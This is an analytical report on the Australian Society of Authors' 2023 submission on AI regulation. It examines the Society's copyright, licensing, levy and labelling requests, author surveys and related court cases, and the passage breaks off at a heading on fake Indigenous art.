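# The Australian Society of Authors' 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI

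## What had the government asked, and for whom did the ASA speak?

In July 2023 the Australian Society of Authors (ASA), the professional association of Australia's writers and illustrators, sent the federal government a submission on regulating artificial intelligence. It was responding to a public consultation on "safe and responsible AI" held by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department). The ASA made eight requests, including that developers disclose the works they use to train AI systems, that creators be able to refuse that use, and that creators be paid when they consent. The ASA was concerned about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content after training on large collections of existing works. It named three risks: copyright infringement and the erosion of authors' rights, weaker incentives to create, and damage to the integrity of publishing.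 It also accepted that AI offers "new opportunities and efficiencies".

The evidence for these requests is *ASA raises concerns with Government about risks of AI* (2023), a summary that the Australian Society of Authors (ASA) published on 26 July 2023. The ASA explained its reasoning more fully in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW* (2023), which it sent to a parliamentary committee in New South Wales on 23 October 2023. The two documents share most of their requests and some of their sentences, but the October document discusses a search tool that *The Atlantic* released only in late September, leaves out the call for international coordination, and adds a demand that AI companies be liable for inaccuracy, bias and misinformation. It therefore shows how the ASA argued three months later and cannot substitute for the federal text.

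### Training data, copyright and licences

To build a text model, a developer gathers a very large body of writing, called the training data. The developer then runs a program that works through this text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model predicts well which word comes next. Image models learn from pictures in broadly the same way. In its New South Wales submission, the ASA listed material that developers had collected from the internet, including digitised books, news articles, Wikipedia, blogs, social media posts, YouTube videos and Flickr images. Developers had disclosed few details, so authors could not tell whether their books were in the collection. Gathering the data is the critical step for copyright law because it involves making copies.

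Copyright in Australia arises automatically, without registration, and gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to copy, publish, communicate and publicly perform it, as the consultancy York Park Group explains in *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*. Anyone else needs the owner's permission, called a licence, to do these things, unless the law makes an exception for a particular purpose. Section 28 of the Copyright Act, for instance, lets teachers perform a play or read out a poem in the classroom. In 2023 technology companies were asking for a new exception for text and data mining, the copying of works for computer analysis, including AI training. A broad exception of that kind would let a developer copy a novel into its training data in Australia without asking or paying the author.

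Where no exception applies, the user needs a licence. Copyright Agency (2025), the body that collects and distributes copyright fees for Australian writers and publishers, distinguishes direct, voluntary collective and statutory licences. A direct licence is a contract between an owner and a user. A publisher, for example, might let a developer train on its older titles for a fee. In voluntary collective licensing, many owners authorise one body to license their works, collect the money and share it out, and an owner who dislikes the terms can stay out. Under a statutory licence, an Act of Parliament permits the use and requires the user to pay, and the owner cannot refuse.

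The ASA asked for opt-in licensing, under which nobody may use a work until its owner has agreed. Direct licences and voluntary collective licences meet that condition. A statutory licence would bring authors money but would not require the owner's agreement. The law firm Thomson Geer, in its account of a policy paper on the subject, listed the drawbacks of requiring consent: the expense of negotiating, especially for small companies; delays to AI projects; the difficulty of finding every owner; and a narrower range of material. A statutory licence avoids most of these drawbacks because owners cannot refuse.

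### The consultation

Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, released the Department's discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023, together with a scientific report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. In the accompanying statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic described the safe use of AI as "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with" and said that Australia should consider whether its existing safeguards were fit for purpose. According to the Australian Government, the discussion paper aimed to identify gaps in the country's governance of AI and seek advice on filling them. Governance here included legislation, standards, frameworks, principles and business practices.

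Much of the paper concerned a risk-based approach, in which the obligations attached to an AI system increase with the harm it could do, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023) explains. A spam filter would attract few obligations, while a system that guides surgery would attract many. The last seven of the paper's 20 questions, reprinted in the law firm Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), dealt with this approach. One was how it might apply to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Another was whether it should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to AI developers, deployers, or both. Earlier questions covered risks that existing regulation missed, measures in other countries, mandatory transparency, and whether Australia should ban some uses of AI.

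None of the paper's 20 questions mentioned copyright explicitly. Copyright Agency pointed this out in *Department of Industry seeking views on AI* (2023), a notice published while the consultation was open, and added that people could still raise the subject in their answers. The omission followed from the paper's scope, which the government had said excluded some issues, including the labour market and skills, national security, and intellectual property. Two of the ASA's three risks fell largely within these exclusions, since infringement is an intellectual property issue and the loss of writers' incomes is in good part a labour market issue. Arts Law, a legal service for artists, objected in its own submission that the paper did not consider the harm AI might do to creators, or its effect on First Nations creators and their cultural heritage.

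Copyright was the responsibility of a different minister, the Attorney-General, who had begun a series of roundtables on copyright reform with 30 organisations on 23 February 2023. The discussion paper referred readers to the roundtables. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Ministerial Roundtable on Copyright*, the meeting on AI took place on 28 and 29 August, more than three weeks after the consultation on safe and responsible AI had closed. The Australian Society of Authors was one of 47 organisations that attended. Creators' groups argued that the law was already clear and needed no new exception, while technology and research bodies thought it was uncertain and suggested that exceptions might be necessary. Almost all participants favoured transparency.

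The ASA therefore made its copyright requests to a department that did not administer copyright, in a consultation that had set the subject aside. This was still reasonable, because the question about gaps in regulation was broad enough to cover the requests, one of them directly answered the question about transparency, and the replies were to inform policy across government. But if the Department said little about copyright in its response, that would be weak evidence that officials had rejected the ASA's case.

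The first deadline for submissions was 26 July 2023, the day the ASA published its summary. The Department then extended it to 4 August, as the trade magazine Books+Publishing reported in *ASA makes submission to inquiry on safe and responsible AI*. The Department received more than 500 submissions and had put them online by 22 September, according to Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). The ASA's was among them, along with submissions from industry bodies, universities, law firms, health organisations and members of the public.

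### The ASA and Olivia Lanchester

In October 2023 the ASA had almost 4,000 members, including novelists, illustrators, historians, journalists, children's writers, cartoonists and academics. Its chief executive was Olivia Lanchester, a former intellectual property lawyer who had also worked briefly as a freelance editor. She had joined the ASA as legal services manager and became chief executive four years later, in 2019, according to Copyright Agency's *Olivia Lanchester to step down as CEO of Australian Society of Authors* (2024). That notice, dated 16 July 2024, announced that she would leave later that year. Lucy Hayward, the marketing and communications manager, succeeded her on 7 October 2024, according to the Australian Society of Authors.

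Lanchester was therefore in charge when the ASA made its submission, but how much of it she wrote is less certain. The July summary does not name her and gives Hayward as the contact. The New South Wales submission lists both women as contacts, with Lanchester first. *Olivia Lanchester*, a Small Press Network biography, gives the closest description of her part, crediting her with leading the ASA's advocacy on copyright reform and on what AI means for authors' careers. When she left, the ASA called her "an early and outspoken advocate in the face of generative AI". These descriptions are good evidence that she directed the campaign, but they do not show that she wrote the submission, which presents the organisation's views.

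Her other posts related to how authors get paid when others use their books. She was a director of the Australian Copyright Council and sat on the board of the International Authors Forum. While she was chief executive, the Australian Government appointed her to chair the Public Lending Right Committee, which approves payments to authors and publishers for the free use of their books in libraries.

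### What the members had said

The ASA surveyed its members and held focus groups with creators to prepare the submission. The survey was probably the one it had run in March or April 2023, since the New South Wales submission describes its preparation in similar terms and links to those results. The ASA's report of 17 May 2023 dates that survey to April, while an update in December dates it to March.

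The Australian Society of Authors' *Survey results* (2023) reports 208 responses. Eighty per cent of respondents did not use generative AI in their writing or illustrating. Roughly 40 did, mostly using ChatGPT, commonly for brainstorming or grammar, and 78% of them said it contributed less than a tenth of their finished work. Among respondents, 74% expressed significant concern about the threat AI posed to their professions, and 72% worried that publishers would begin to generate books with it. Fifty-one per cent expected AI to harm their own future income, and 24% did not know whether it would.

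Ninety-two per cent of respondents thought readers should know when AI had created all or part of a work, and the same share wanted a code of conduct for publishing. Eighty-seven per cent said authors and illustrators should receive compensation when their books are used to train AI, and 80% said they should receive credit.

Agreement thinned out once the ASA asked about the means:

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Mixed feelings |
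|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support collective licensing for AI training? | 53% | 9% | 19% | 19% |
| Would you take part in such a system? | 45% | 19% | 36% | not reported |

Twice as many people said they would stay out of a collective scheme as opposed its existence, so some of the doubters had already decided not to join. Many commented that they would prefer an opt-out option. If they meant a system in which use is lawful until an author objects, the ASA went further on their behalf in July when it asked for opt-in, but they may simply have wanted to be able to refuse.

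The 208 responses came from about one in twenty ASA members. If the ASA had chosen those members at random, the margin of error on a figure near 50% would have been about seven percentage points. The majority for compensation would still be clear, while the 53% for collective licensing might not reflect a majority of members. But members chose whether to reply, and those who were worried about AI had more reason to, a bias that a margin of error does not measure. The ASA's report also gives no profile of the respondents by age, income or type of work, so readers cannot check whether they resembled the membership.

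Later surveys offer a partial check. The ASA asked again in November 2023, and *An update on our artificial intelligence advocacy* (2023) records that 96% wanted compensation, 59% favoured a levy to pay authors for training, and 56% supported collective licensing. Only 3% agreed to the use of their books in training. The share who did not use generative AI was 96%, up from 80% in the autumn, and it is hard to believe that use really fell that much in eight months. The Australian Society of Authors reported that 21% used it in a later survey of 928 people, which was also open to non-members. When Arts Law and the National Association for the Visual Arts surveyed creators in July 2023, with the ASA's support, almost 40% were using AI tools. Estimates of use evidently depend a good deal on who answers, but the demand for payment has persisted across every ASA survey.

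Authors elsewhere were more supportive of collective licensing. In the United States, 65% of authors in an Authors Guild survey supported it and 27% were unsure, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Contract Clause Changes to Account for AI*. In Britain, about 81% of 13,574 respondents would welcome it, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, but all of them belonged to a society that exists to license authors' work and collect payments for them.

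Support for compensation also doesn't show that authors would agree to license their work. At the end of 2024, researchers at Macquarie University asked 419 ASA members, again volunteers, whether they would consent to AI training on their work. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, found that 91% thought unpaid training unfair, much as the 2023 survey would suggest. Yet 79% would not allow training on their existing works even if they were paid. Many of the authors who told the ASA in 2023 that developers should pay may have wanted payment for work already taken but been unwilling to license their next book.

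## What did the ASA ask for on copyright and training data?

Three of the eight requests concerned the books, articles and pictures that developers use to build generative AI. The Australian Society of Authors worded them in July 2023 as follows:

- Disclosure: AI companies "should be transparent about the works included in training datasets".
- Opt-in licensing: creators should be able "to prohibit or authorise the exploitation of their works", and should be compensated.
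- No new exception: the Copyright Act should not gain any exception that would "permit copying or mining of copyright works for AI-training purposes".

When the ASA repeated the licensing request in October, it sought the right of refusal for "copyright owners" instead of "creators". Creators often don't own the copyright in their work. A novelist may have signed the relevant rights over to a publisher, which could then agree to AI training and pay her whatever share her contract provides. The ASA did not address this problem until 2025.

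The ASA based its requests on fairness. It argued that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had built potentially lucrative software out of creators' work without asking or crediting the creators or sharing any of the profit with them. In the ASA's *ASA response to use of Australian books to train AI* (2023), Lanchester compared the AI business to a supermarket that takes customers' money for fruit and vegetables and passes none of it to the farmers. She added that the ASA was not against technology, and that developers could have built AI with "transparency, permission and payment".

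The comparison is imperfect because a supermarket resells the farmer's fruit, while a ChatGPT subscriber is not usually buying a copy of anyone's novel. But copyright covers making copies even if no one sells them, and the ASA's legal complaint was about the copies developers made for training.

The ASA also relied on moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work. In Australia, these include the right to be named as the author, the right not to have the work credited to someone else, and the right to object to treatment that damages the author's reputation. The ASA argued in October 2023 that creators deserve credit when AI systems exploit their work, and that a duty to disclose training data fits with these rights. Being listed among many thousands of titles would give an author little credit, but without a list authors can't ask for any.

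### Where Australian law stops

The ASA stated in one heading of its October submission that developers had built generative AI models "unlawfully". Under the next heading, it conceded that Australian law was unlikely to apply to the copying, although the copying would have been unlawful if it had occurred in Australia. The ASA wrote that the Copyright Act offered authors no protection against technology companies operating overseas.

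The difficulty is that copyright is territorial. Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* (2026), an article based on the views of the copyright scholar David Lindsay, explains that a claim can succeed only under the law of the place where the infringement happened. If a company copies a novel onto a server in California, the novelist must rely on American law, even if she wrote the book in Hobart and Australians pay to use the company's product. Whether the models were "unlawfully" built therefore depended largely on American courts, which had not yet decided the question in October 2023.

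Keeping the Copyright Act unchanged therefore protects authors only against copying in Australia. That protection is useful and may become more so. More than 150 data centres already operate in the country, according to Thomson Reuters, and developers use some of them to train generative AI. A broad exception would remove the protection. But a developer that trains in the United States has no obligations under Australian law with or without an exception, so the government's later decision to rule one out does not by itself change that developer's position.

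To reach those companies, the ASA needed a rule about selling AI products in Australia, because the government can set conditions on sales there but cannot apply its Copyright Act to servers overseas. Without legal remedies, the ASA wrote, authors relied on government pressure, "in the form of a new Code of Conduct or similar".

### A novelist finds her book in Books3

Books3 is a dataset of about 183,000 books downloaded from pirate sources. After *The Atlantic* made it searchable in late September 2023, more than 150 authors told the ASA within days that they had found their books there. The Australian Publishers Association counted about 18,000 Australian titles in it, according to The Daily Aus' *18,000 Australian books allegedly stolen to train AI*. That would be about a tenth of the dataset, which suggests that the count used a broad definition of an Australian title.

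Suppose a Melbourne novelist learns that her book is in the list only because a magazine published a search tool. A duty to disclose training data would have given her this information without the tool, and would have covered other collections too. For example, OpenAI had described two sets of books, Books1 and Books2, without listing their contents, and the ASA suspected that they came largely from pirate sites. Neither opt-in licensing nor an unchanged Copyright Act would help the novelist at this stage.

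She must then prove that a particular company copied her book. Finding its title in Books3 is not enough, because developers chose which datasets to use, and the ASA itself did not know whether OpenAI had used this one. Disclosure would show whether her book was used if companies had to name the works used to train each model, but it might not if they could publish a summary instead. The ASA cited the draft European AI law as a precedent, and its standing policy page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes that law as requiring a summary. Opt-in licensing would help indirectly, because a developer that licenses books has to keep records of them.

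Her claim depends on where the copying occurred. If a developer copied the book in Australia, she can sue under the Act as it stands, but a broad exception could take away that right. If the developer copied it in the United States, disclosure would give her evidence for a lawsuit there, but the developer could plead "fair use", a flexible defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

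Payment is the hardest step. Opt-in licensing would let her set a price or refuse, but only before a developer copies the book, and this book has already been copied. To be paid for that, she would need a court award, a settlement, or a law requiring payment for past use, and none of the three requests clearly included such a law. Opt-in licensing could do more for her next novel if Australia found a way to impose it on companies that train their models outside Australia.

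### The News Media Bargaining Code as a model

The ASA suggested a law modelled on the News Media Bargaining Code, which Australia passed in 2021 to make Google and Facebook pay Australian news publishers. Under the code, the Treasurer can "designate" a platform, which must then bargain with news businesses. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses between their final offers. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers to avoid designation, and the Treasurer designated neither. The ASA argued that the companies would never have paid without the threat of designation, and that a similar law could push AI companies into "fair collective licensing" with writers and illustrators.

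The threat worked only while the platforms wanted to carry news. In March 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The Treasurer could have designated Meta, but Meta could have responded by removing news from Facebook, as it had done in Canada in 2023, which would have left little to bargain over.

Parliament passed a replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive, on 20 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that it applies to those four companies whether or not they carry news. Each must pay a levy of 2.5% of its local advertising revenue unless it reaches deals with at least eight publishers, according to SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms to pay* (2026). A platform with $1 billion in such revenue would owe $25 million. Each dollar it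 spends on deals with large publishers reduces the levy by $1.50, and each dollar spent on deals with smaller ones reduces it by $2, although no single deal can count for more than a quarter of the levy. The platform could therefore cancel the levy by spending about $16.7 million on deals with large publishers.

Authors gain nothing directly from this. The scheme doesn't cover AI platforms, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) noted, and qualifying deals must concern news. Google can reduce its levy by paying a newspaper for its journalism, but not by licensing novels to train its AI models. Lindsay has suggested a version that would charge AI developers a levy unless they negotiated licences.

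The precedent is therefore weaker than it looked in October 2023, though in one respect it may suit books better than news. Meta could remove news from Facebook quickly, but a developer cannot easily remove a novel from a trained model, and might have to withdraw the product from Australia to avoid paying. Authors are otherwise in a worse position than news companies, because a few large companies own much of the Australian news media, while thousands of writers would have to bargain together. Barely half of the ASA's survey respondents supported collective licensing. The United States would probably object as well. *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reports that the White House called the draft news law "foreign extortion", and Lindsay expects similar opposition to any such scheme for AI.

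### The 2025 code of conduct

The ASA turned the idea into a detailed proposal in September 2025, when Hayward was chief executive. It was responding to an inquiry by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which had raised the possibility of a text and data mining exception. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) asked for a mandatory code of conduct covering every AI company that operates in the Australian market. It cited the codes that already govern other industries as its precedent, rather than the news code it had cited before. By then it also had more evidence of copying. Around March 2025, almost 1,900 members had reported finding about 12,000 books in Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library that Meta had used for training.

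| Matter | Requests as summarised in July 2023 | Code proposed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Works included in training datasets | Training data and where the developer obtained it |
| Future training | Creators can authorise or prohibit use, and receive payment | Developers must negotiate direct or voluntary collective licences |
| Past training | No separate request | Compensation for as long as the work remains in the model |
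| Authors' share | Not specified | Minimum percentages, less a small agency fee |
| Indigenous cultural material | Concern about fake art and appropriation | Developers must follow Indigenous protocols |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Significant penalties |

The code would fill the main gaps in the Melbourne novelist's case. To do business in Australia, a developer would have to pay for a book it had already copied overseas, so she would not have to prove infringement under Australian law. The code would also prevent a publisher or collecting society from keeping most of the money.

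The ASA did not say how anyone would calculate "fair compensation" for one novel among millions of works, or who would settle disagreements, a role the news code gave to an arbitrator. Paying for past use also departs from the principle of consent, because an author who would have refused at any price can only receive money. The ASA said it was too late to seek consent for works that had already been used.

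### The case for an exception

The strongest opposition in the 2023 consultation came from the Australian Digital Alliance, a coalition whose members include universities, schools, libraries and technology companies. In its *Submission in response to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023), the Alliance agreed with the ASA that training in Australia on unlicensed works might infringe copyright, but it was less sure that every step of training counts as copying. It argued that this uncertainty put Australian developers at a disadvantage against competitors in the United States, Japan, Singapore and other places with more permissive laws. It proposed a broad, flexible exception for uses such as machine learning. The Australian Law Reform Commission and the Productivity Commission had both recommended a general fair use exception years earlier.

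The Alliance did not think licensing could solve the problem. It thought getting permission directly from every owner was impractical. Collective licences would reduce the work, but some types of material have no collecting society and some owners do not belong to one. It also feared that collecting societies would use their market power to harm competition, and thought existing oversight was too weak to prevent this.

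The ASA's fullest reply is in its 2025 submission. It argued that companies spending billions of dollars on computing power can afford licences, and that a market for licences had already begun. Microsoft had reached an agreement with HarperCollins to train on some of the publisher's older non-fiction, and authors who opted in were offered US$2,500 a title for three years. The ASA also understood that copyright was not an obstacle to Australian companies developing models, such as Maincode's Matilda. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher and author, told the ASA that plenty of text was available either out of copyright or with consent.

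It also disputed the comparison with other countries. Singapore's exception applies only if the developer had lawful access to the material, which would rule out a pirated collection like Books3. Japan's does not cover training intended to generate material similar to the works used, and the European Union adopted its exceptions before generative AI existed. Australia has also signed the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that allows exceptions only if they apply in special cases, do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The ASA argued that an exception for generative AI would fail all three conditions, because it would affect nearly every creator and undercut a licensing market that was just starting.

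These arguments only partly answer the Alliance. The largest companies are wealthy, but a small Australian firm may not be, and one local model does not prove that copyright was no obstacle for other developers. Licensing a few thousand books from HarperCollins is also much easier than licensing blogs and photographs from millions of owners. But publishers and collecting societies already exist to grant permission for books, so the Alliance's practical objection is weakest for the works that most ASA members produce.

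Both organisations objected that developers in Australia need licences while their overseas competitors may not. The Alliance would exempt Australian developers from licensing, while the ASA would require overseas developers to pay as well. The choice depends on whether Australia could make large foreign companies pay. If it could not, refusing an exception would leave local developers with a cost that their competitors avoid.

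### What the courts have decided

An English case has tested whether copyright owners can avoid the territorial limit. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and abandoned that part of its claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing product, and therefore unlawful to import, because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, according to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

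That reasoning would have suited Australian authors, but the High Court rejected it on 4 November 2025. The judge held that the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. According to LexBlog, she also found that offering the model for download in the UK would be an infringement if the model could count as an infringing copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports, so the main finding may be overturned.

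In the same month, a Munich court took the opposite view of what a model contains, ruling in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI that a model which has memorised protected material reproduces it. Lindsay thinks the court "stretched things". Neither ruling binds Australian judges. If they followed the Munich ruling, a model stored on an Australian server could itself be an infringing copy made in Australia, wherever it was trained. But that would help only authors whose text the model had memorised, and a company can serve Australian customers from computers overseas.

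American litigation has brought authors compensation for piracy, but not for training. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books without permission was fair use, but that Anthropic's piracy was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the first payments were due in the week of 23 November. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of a novel may train on it without a licence, whereas the ASA wanted an opt-in system. However, his ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued, and other American cases continue.

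Australians can share in the Anthropic settlement, but its conditions exclude many of them. The Australian Society of Authors' *The Anthropic settlement* (2025) explained that a book must have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and that Anthropic must have downloaded it from the pirate collections LibGen or PiLiMi. The book must also have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Australian copyright needs no registration, so an author published only in Australia had little reason to register in the US. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* reports that only about 500,000 of the roughly seven million works in the pirated collections qualified.

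Finding her book in Books3 would not be enough to qualify the Melbourne novelist. She could have claimed if the book was also in one of the two collections and an American publisher had registered it in time. The first instalment is US$2,203.56 a title, of which she would receive about US$1,100 under the usual equal split. More would follow. If nobody had registered the book, she would receive nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded it from the same pirate site.

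## What did it ask for on incomes, labelling and the safety of AI?

Licensing would pay authors for the use of their books, but it would not help an author who loses a copywriting job to ChatGPT. To address this wider harm to creators, and risks to readers and the public, the ASA also asked for a new source of income for creators, labels on AI-generated products, human oversight, an expert group for the arts, a slowdown in training the most powerful systems, and coordination with other countries.

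### The argument about incomes

In its October 2023 submission, the Australian Society of Authors (ASA) cited Macquarie University research showing that writers earned an average of $18,200 a year from their creative practice. Many therefore also do copywriting, freelance writing or concept art. These jobs provide income and teach skills that authors need later, but the ASA expected AI to take them over. It also expected AI-generated books to crowd a market in which authors already struggled to find readers. Some people were using AI to create "a book in a day" and selling the books on Amazon, which had responded by limiting self-publishers to three books a day. The ASA concluded that, with earnings so low, even a small disruption could permanently drive out many professional writers, and Australia would lose their perspectives.

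The last step is the least certain, because an author who earns little from books already lives mostly on other income and might keep writing if the books earned even less. The ASA observed that people "actively want to make art". It also raised a likelier result, that only those with other means could afford to write.

In a submission on the next National Cultural Policy, the Australian Society of Authors (2026) cited a 2024 study that put writers' average creative income at $16,100 but the median at only $6,500. It presented the average as the latest stage of a decline from $22,000 in the early 2000s, though the figures come from different studies and do not form a clean trend. Earnings had already fallen to $18,200 before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI did not start the decline, but it may be making it worse.

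### Reported and expected losses

Later surveys asked authors whether they had already lost work to AI. Liang and colleagues surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors (ASA), and the ASA itself surveyed 928 people. In Britain, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

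| Respondents | Losses they reported | Losses they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 419 ASA members | 7% were certain they had lost job opportunities to AI; 18% thought it possible | 70% thought it at least possible that AI would threaten their current paid work |
| 258 UK novelists | 39% said AI had already reduced their income | 85% expected their income to fall; 51% thought AI likely to replace their work entirely |
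| 928 authors and illustrators | 6% had lost job opportunities; 47% were unsure | Not reported |

Far more people expected losses than reported them. The 7% in the Macquarie survey is about 29 people, and only 1% were certain that a client had asked them to accept lower pay on the assumption that they would use AI. The British figure may be higher partly because Collett asked about income in general, while the Australian surveys asked about lost job opportunities. All three surveys relied on authors' own judgements, which could overstate or understate the losses. An author may wrongly blame AI for a poor year, or never hear about a commission that was given to AI instead.

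In the ASA's surveys, the share of respondents reporting lost opportunities rose from 4% to 6%, but the later survey was the first to include non-members, so the change may mean little. The ASA acknowledged that such losses were "not happening on a large scale yet". Graphic designers, illustrators, copywriters and editors were among those affected, which fits the ASA's argument about side jobs. Fewer respondents, only 2%, knew of AI-generated knock-offs of their work, although 89% worried that AI could copy their style.

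Job and sales data give a more direct measure. In its 2026 submission, the Australian Society of Authors (ASA) cited a *Harvard Business Review* article reporting that writing jobs fell by 30% and image-creation jobs by 17% after the launch of ChatGPT. It also cited the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books appearing on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. These findings support the claims about side jobs and a crowded market, but they do not show how much Australian authors lost, which the ASA said nobody had tried to measure. The surveys did not follow authors over time to see who gave up writing, so the claim that small losses end careers is still a prediction.

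### A levy on AI

In 2023 the ASA asked the government to consider paying creators through either a cultural levy on AI products and services or a universal basic income. A levy is practical because nobody needs to work out how much each book contributed to a model. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) also proposes a levy, with a trust to distribute the proceeds, and calls for enough disclosure to support fair payment "without requiring perfect attribution".

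The ASA cited as a precedent the levies that various countries had placed on blank tapes to compensate creators for copying. It did not mention that the High Court had struck down Australia's own scheme.

Parliament had created the scheme in 1989 because people were taping music at home and copyright owners could not realistically sue them all. The law permitted home taping for private use. In return, sellers of blank tapes had to pay a "royalty" on each tape longer than 30 minutes, and a collecting society was to pass the money to copyright owners. Tape manufacturers challenged the law, and in 1993 the court ruled in their favour, four to three.

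Challis (1994) explains in *Ejecting the Blank Tape Levy* that the majority held the payment to be a tax. It was not a true royalty, because the sellers who paid it received no right in return. Under section 55 of the Constitution, a law that imposes a tax must deal only with taxation. This protects the Senate, which cannot amend such laws and might otherwise have to accept unrelated measures along with a tax. Because the 1989 law also permitted home taping and arranged payments to owners, the whole scheme was invalid. The dissenting judges regarded the levy as a debt to a private collecting society.

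Under the ruling, Parliament could still tax AI companies, but it would have to impose the levy in an Act that did nothing else and set up the fund for creators in another. Calling the levy a royalty would not avoid this requirement unless companies received a right to use creators' works and paid according to that use. A compulsory scheme of that kind would be a statutory licence, not the opt-in licensing that the ASA wanted. The blank tape scheme was an awkward precedent for the ASA here too, because it would have paid copyright owners but removed their right to object to home taping.

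AI companies made a similar offer in 2026. So (2026) reports in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that they proposed a fund for creatives while Anthropic sought to train its models legally in Australia. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* argues for combining a training permit with a fund, which it says would pay creators more than direct negotiation is likely to. In a letter to the prime minister, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations objected to any scheme that protected developers from copyright claims in exchange for payments into a pool. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) asked writers to sign a statement opposing the government's plans. The ASA's levy differed from these funds because companies would pay it without gaining any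 right to copy.

By May 2026 the ASA had made its proposed levy temporary. AI providers that had exploited Australian works would pay it for three years, and collecting societies would distribute the money to individual creators annually. The ASA now cited Australia's levy on major banks and the News Bargaining Incentive as precedents. The bank levy is a safer legal model than the blank tape scheme, but its revenue goes into the general budget, so it is not a model for paying a particular group.

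The ASA did not propose a rate for the levy or say which creators would be eligible for payments. Paying $5,000 a year to each of its roughly 4,500 members would cost $22.5 million a year, and the fund was meant for other creators as well. Limiting the levy to companies that had used Australian works would again raise the problem of proving that use. The ASA suggested elsewhere in the submission that the law could presume use unless a developer showed otherwise.

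### A basic income for 300 authors

The ASA's October 2023 submission referred to calls for a universal basic income "for creators", although a universal basic income would go to everyone. In May 2026 the ASA proposed a much narrower three-year pilot for 300 authors. It did not specify the payment, but its main example was an Irish scheme that paid artists €325 a week. At the exchange rate used elsewhere in the submission, that is about $27,700 a year, so 300 places would cost roughly $8.3 million annually.

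The ASA cited an analysis of Ireland's scheme that found a return of €1.39 for every euro spent. Ireland has since made the scheme permanent. The return is an estimated benefit to society, so the Irish government did not necessarily recover its money. The ASA presented the pilot as a response to 25 years of falling earnings, so the case for it does not depend on proving that AI caused the fall.

### Labels for AI-generated products

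In October 2023 the ASA suggested classifying goods and services as "AI-free", "AI-augmented or assisted" or "AI-generated" to give consumers transparency and choice. Mandatory industry codes could set the details, with penalties for breaking them.

A novelist might write every sentence herself but use ChatGPT for research and an AI tool to correct her grammar. Read literally, the label "AI-assisted" would cover her book as well as a novel whose plot and several chapters came from a model. Her habits would not be unusual. In the ASA's survey of 928 people, some of those who used AI mentioned using it for research, for spelling or as a thesaurus. A third of Collett's novelists used AI, mainly for tasks they considered non-creative. Counting such uses would deny these authors the "AI-free" label, while ignoring them would make the label literally untrue. The line between assisted and generated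 is also unclear, since an author might rewrite a machine's draft until little of it remains.

Checking the labels would be harder still, because nobody can tell from a finished book whether a model suggested the plot. OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text because of its low accuracy on 20 July 2023, six days before the ASA published its summary. Publishers would have to rely largely on authors' declarations, perhaps backed by contracts and saved drafts, and people who mass-produce AI books to sell on Amazon have the least reason to declare their use of AI honestly.

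Some in publishing prefer to label human work instead. The Authors Guild has a "Human Authored" certification mark, and Kevin Duffy, founder of the British publisher Bluemoose Books, said his company would put an "AI free" stamp on its covers. In 2026 the ASA asked for a simpler rule that AI providers disclose AI-generated content through labels or watermarks. That would be easier to enforce against a few large companies, although rewriting a text can remove its watermark.

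Labels also help authors only if readers prefer human work. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the University of Cambridge findings, worried that readers would choose cheaper AI books, just as they buy machine-made jumpers over hand-knitted ones.

### Fake Indigenous art

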